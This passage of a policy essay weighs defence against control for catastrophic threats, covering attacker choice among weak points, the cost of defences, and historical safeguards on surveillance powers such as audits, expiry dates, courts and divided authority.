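Defence could deter some attackers whom punishment would not. Prison does not deter somebody who expects to die, but an attacker who wants millions of deaths may well give up if the attack would probably fail. This would work only if the defences were real and visible. Many experts think the United States is more vulnerable to biological threats than ever, according to a workshop report by CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

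### One undefended route

The main objection to relying on defence, according to the LessWrong post, is that a defender must cover every threat while an attacker can pick one. Its example is an attacker who releases two diseases at once to overwhelm a defence prepared for one. Missile interceptors have the same problem, because an enemy can build more missiles or put the bomb in a shipping container. Defences that work against ordinary pathogens might not work against mirror bacteria, which could defeat plans that rely on antibiotics.

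Suppose, for example, that there are ten routes of attack, nine of which fail 99 per cent of the time and one of which fails half the time. An attacker who picks at random succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. One who knows which route is poorly defended succeeds 50 per cent of the time, however good the other nine defences are.

But the post also claims, without a derivation, that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats. If every threat needed its own defence, the cost would grow in proportion to the number of threats. It would grow more slowly if some defences worked against several threats. A filter that removes airborne particles does so however many new diseases are in the room, even if the microbes are mirror images. Vaccines and antibiotics are much more specific, so the objection about cost is far stronger against them.

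If defence is hopeless because attackers can search for its weak point, control is hopeless for the same reason. A surveillance system has to cover every country, and a DNA screening rule has to cover every supplier, while an attacker needs only one gap.

Defence could replace much of the control needed against contagious disease, where small reductions in spread add up, but it could do almost nothing against a homemade nuclear bomb. Bostrom observes that protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible, in which case a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make would stay vulnerable for as long as people knew how to make them. Moving everyone out of the cities would limit the deaths, but it would sacrifice the civilisation that the defence was meant to save.

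### Limits on the controllers

Where some control is unavoidable, the evidence on safeguards is more encouraging than the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" suggests, but almost all of it comes from countries with courts and elections.

A narrow mandate is much more reliable when the system's design prevents other uses than when officials only promise to avoid them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's government assured people that it would use data from its contact-tracing programme only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already used it in a murder case. After protests, parliament limited such use to serious crimes. Apple and Google designed a system for other countries that kept the record of contacts on each person's phone, so there was no central store for the police to request.

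Outside audit has also changed behaviour. Justice Department audits, reported to the court that oversees American intelligence surveillance, found that FBI staff had improperly searched a database of foreign intelligence more than 278,000 times. The FBI then changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching the database, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans' data fell from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the next year. One hacking investigation had inflated the first figure, but the fall was more than four fifths even without it. The auditors had access to the search logs and a judge willing to read their findings. A president can easily weaken a body without such backing, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's loss of its quorum in 2025 showed.

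Expiry dates force a decision that officials would rather avoid. Congress set an end date for the Patriot Act's power to collect business records, which the telephone records programme relied on. It renewed the power several times with few changes, so the date had little effect at first. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, however, the 2015 deadline helped opponents end bulk collection, and the power lapsed in 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree. In Hungary, by contrast, parliament let the government rule by decree in March 2020 with no end date. It withdrew that power in June, but the government ruled under some form of emergency for most of the next five years. An end date seems to work when somebody knows enough about the programme to argue against renewal.

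Courts can also reverse a control after it takes effect. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online commerce. The reversal took most of a decade, a delay that is tolerable when a technology has been wrongly restricted but not when a suspect has been wrongly imprisoned.

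A government can guard against capture by separating the office that promotes an industry from the one that polices it. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and policed nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety to a new commission. Critics have accused the new commission of deferring to industry too, so separation is only a partial remedy. The Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, now tests AI models and verifies DNA screening.

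A world authority would have no outside court or rival to correct it, so the check would have to be inside. One method is to divide the power to act among several states. Suppose that each of five states has a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse, and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to act in a real emergency:

| Who must agree | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance of acting in a real emergency |
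|---|---|---|
| One state | 10% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring any three of the five to agree does better on both counts than trusting one state, while requiring unanimity, as the Security Council does of its permanent members, would block action in four emergencies out of ten. The figures assume the five decide independently. If three were close allies who voted together, the arrangement would be no safer than leaving the decision to one state.
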